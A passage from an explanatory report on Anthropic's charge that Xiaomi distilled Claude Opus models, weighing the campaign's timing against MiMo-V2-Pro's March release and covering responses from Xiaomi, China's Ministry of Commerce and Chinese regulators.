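Anthropic says the campaigns targeted its Opus models but names no version in Xiaomi's case. The most likely target is Claude Opus 4.6, which was the newest Opus model until Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 in April. MiMo-V2-Pro is the only Xiaomi model Anthropic names. Anthropic suggests that Xiaomi may have offered the free trial to collect sessions for distillation. This is the most speculative part of the charge, since companies often give a new model away for a week to attract users.

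The evidence comes from Anthropic's own records, which outsiders can't inspect, and Anthropic competes with Xiaomi. Anthropic says it attributes the campaigns to the companies "with high confidence".

### Why the charge can't explain the March results

The campaign Anthropic describes took place almost entirely after MiMo-V2-Pro's release on 18 March. Most of it began as the free trial was ending, which was in the last week of March or later because Xiaomi had extended the trial beyond the one week it first announced. Anthropic also says the data was for future models.

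If the 20 days of activity were consecutive and reached into April, they could have begun as early as 13 March, five days before the launch. RTHK (2026) reported that Hunter Alpha, the test version of the model, had been collecting free traffic since 11 March. But Artificial Analysis had scored the model by 18 March, when Xiaomi quoted its rank, and a few days of data could hardly have been used to train the finished model by then.

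Xiaomi also probably did not use the data to improve MiMo-V2-Pro while the model was on sale, because its rating for office work was slightly lower in late April than in March.

Anthropic had made a similar accusation on 23 February, before the launch. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Says DeepSeek, MiniMax Distilled AI Models for Gains* (2026) names DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot, which Anthropic accused of more than 16 million exchanges with Claude in total, but not Xiaomi. Neither accusation therefore covers the period in which Xiaomi trained MiMo-V2-Pro. Anthropic has not said that the model was distilled from Claude, but this doesn't rule out the possibility.

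The charge matters more for the later models. MiMo-V2.5-Pro came out in April, around the time the campaign ended, and MiMo-V2.6-Pro came out five months later. Either could have benefited, but Anthropic doesn't say which models Xiaomi trained on the data or how much they gained.

Xiaomi lists "distillation" from its own models among the training methods for MiMo-V2.5-Pro, which is not an admission of Anthropic's charge. Xiaomi first trains several specialist models, for example in mathematics or tool use, and then trains the final model to learn from all of them.

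### The replies from Xiaomi and Beijing

Xiaomi had not formally answered the accusation by 24 September, two weeks after Anthropic made it, according to Goodtech.

The Chinese government's best-known reply came a day before Anthropic's publication and addressed a different accusation. On 8 September, three US agencies, including the National Security Agency, accused Chinese companies of "industrial-scale" distillation. They named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu, but not Xiaomi.

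China's Ministry of Commerce called the allegations groundless and without legal basis, according to Chen and Li's *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (2026) in the state-run Global Times. A spokesperson described distillation as a common and neutral technique that American companies also use, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese firms. Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于"蒸馏"训练* (2026) reported this position alongside Anthropic's charge, but made clear that the ministry had been responding to US officials.

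The ministry had already made this argument in July, after US accusations about Moonshot's Kimi K3. It said that Chinese companies have not distilled from American models and that distillation is widespread in both countries, according to the summary accompanying *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

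The second part doesn't really answer Anthropic, which agrees that distillation is a normal method. The dispute is over whether a company may distill a competitor's model without permission, and what happened to customers' data. The ministry and Anthropic contradict each other on the first part, and neither has published evidence that would let outsiders decide who is right.

China's internet regulator opened an investigation into DeepSeek and Moonshot over sensitive user data that may have reached Anthropic, according to The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic*. Stan (2026), in *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named*, adds that the investigation does not focus on Alibaba's much larger campaign. Neither report names Xiaomi as a target, although Anthropic accuses it, too, of feeding its users' conversations into Claude.
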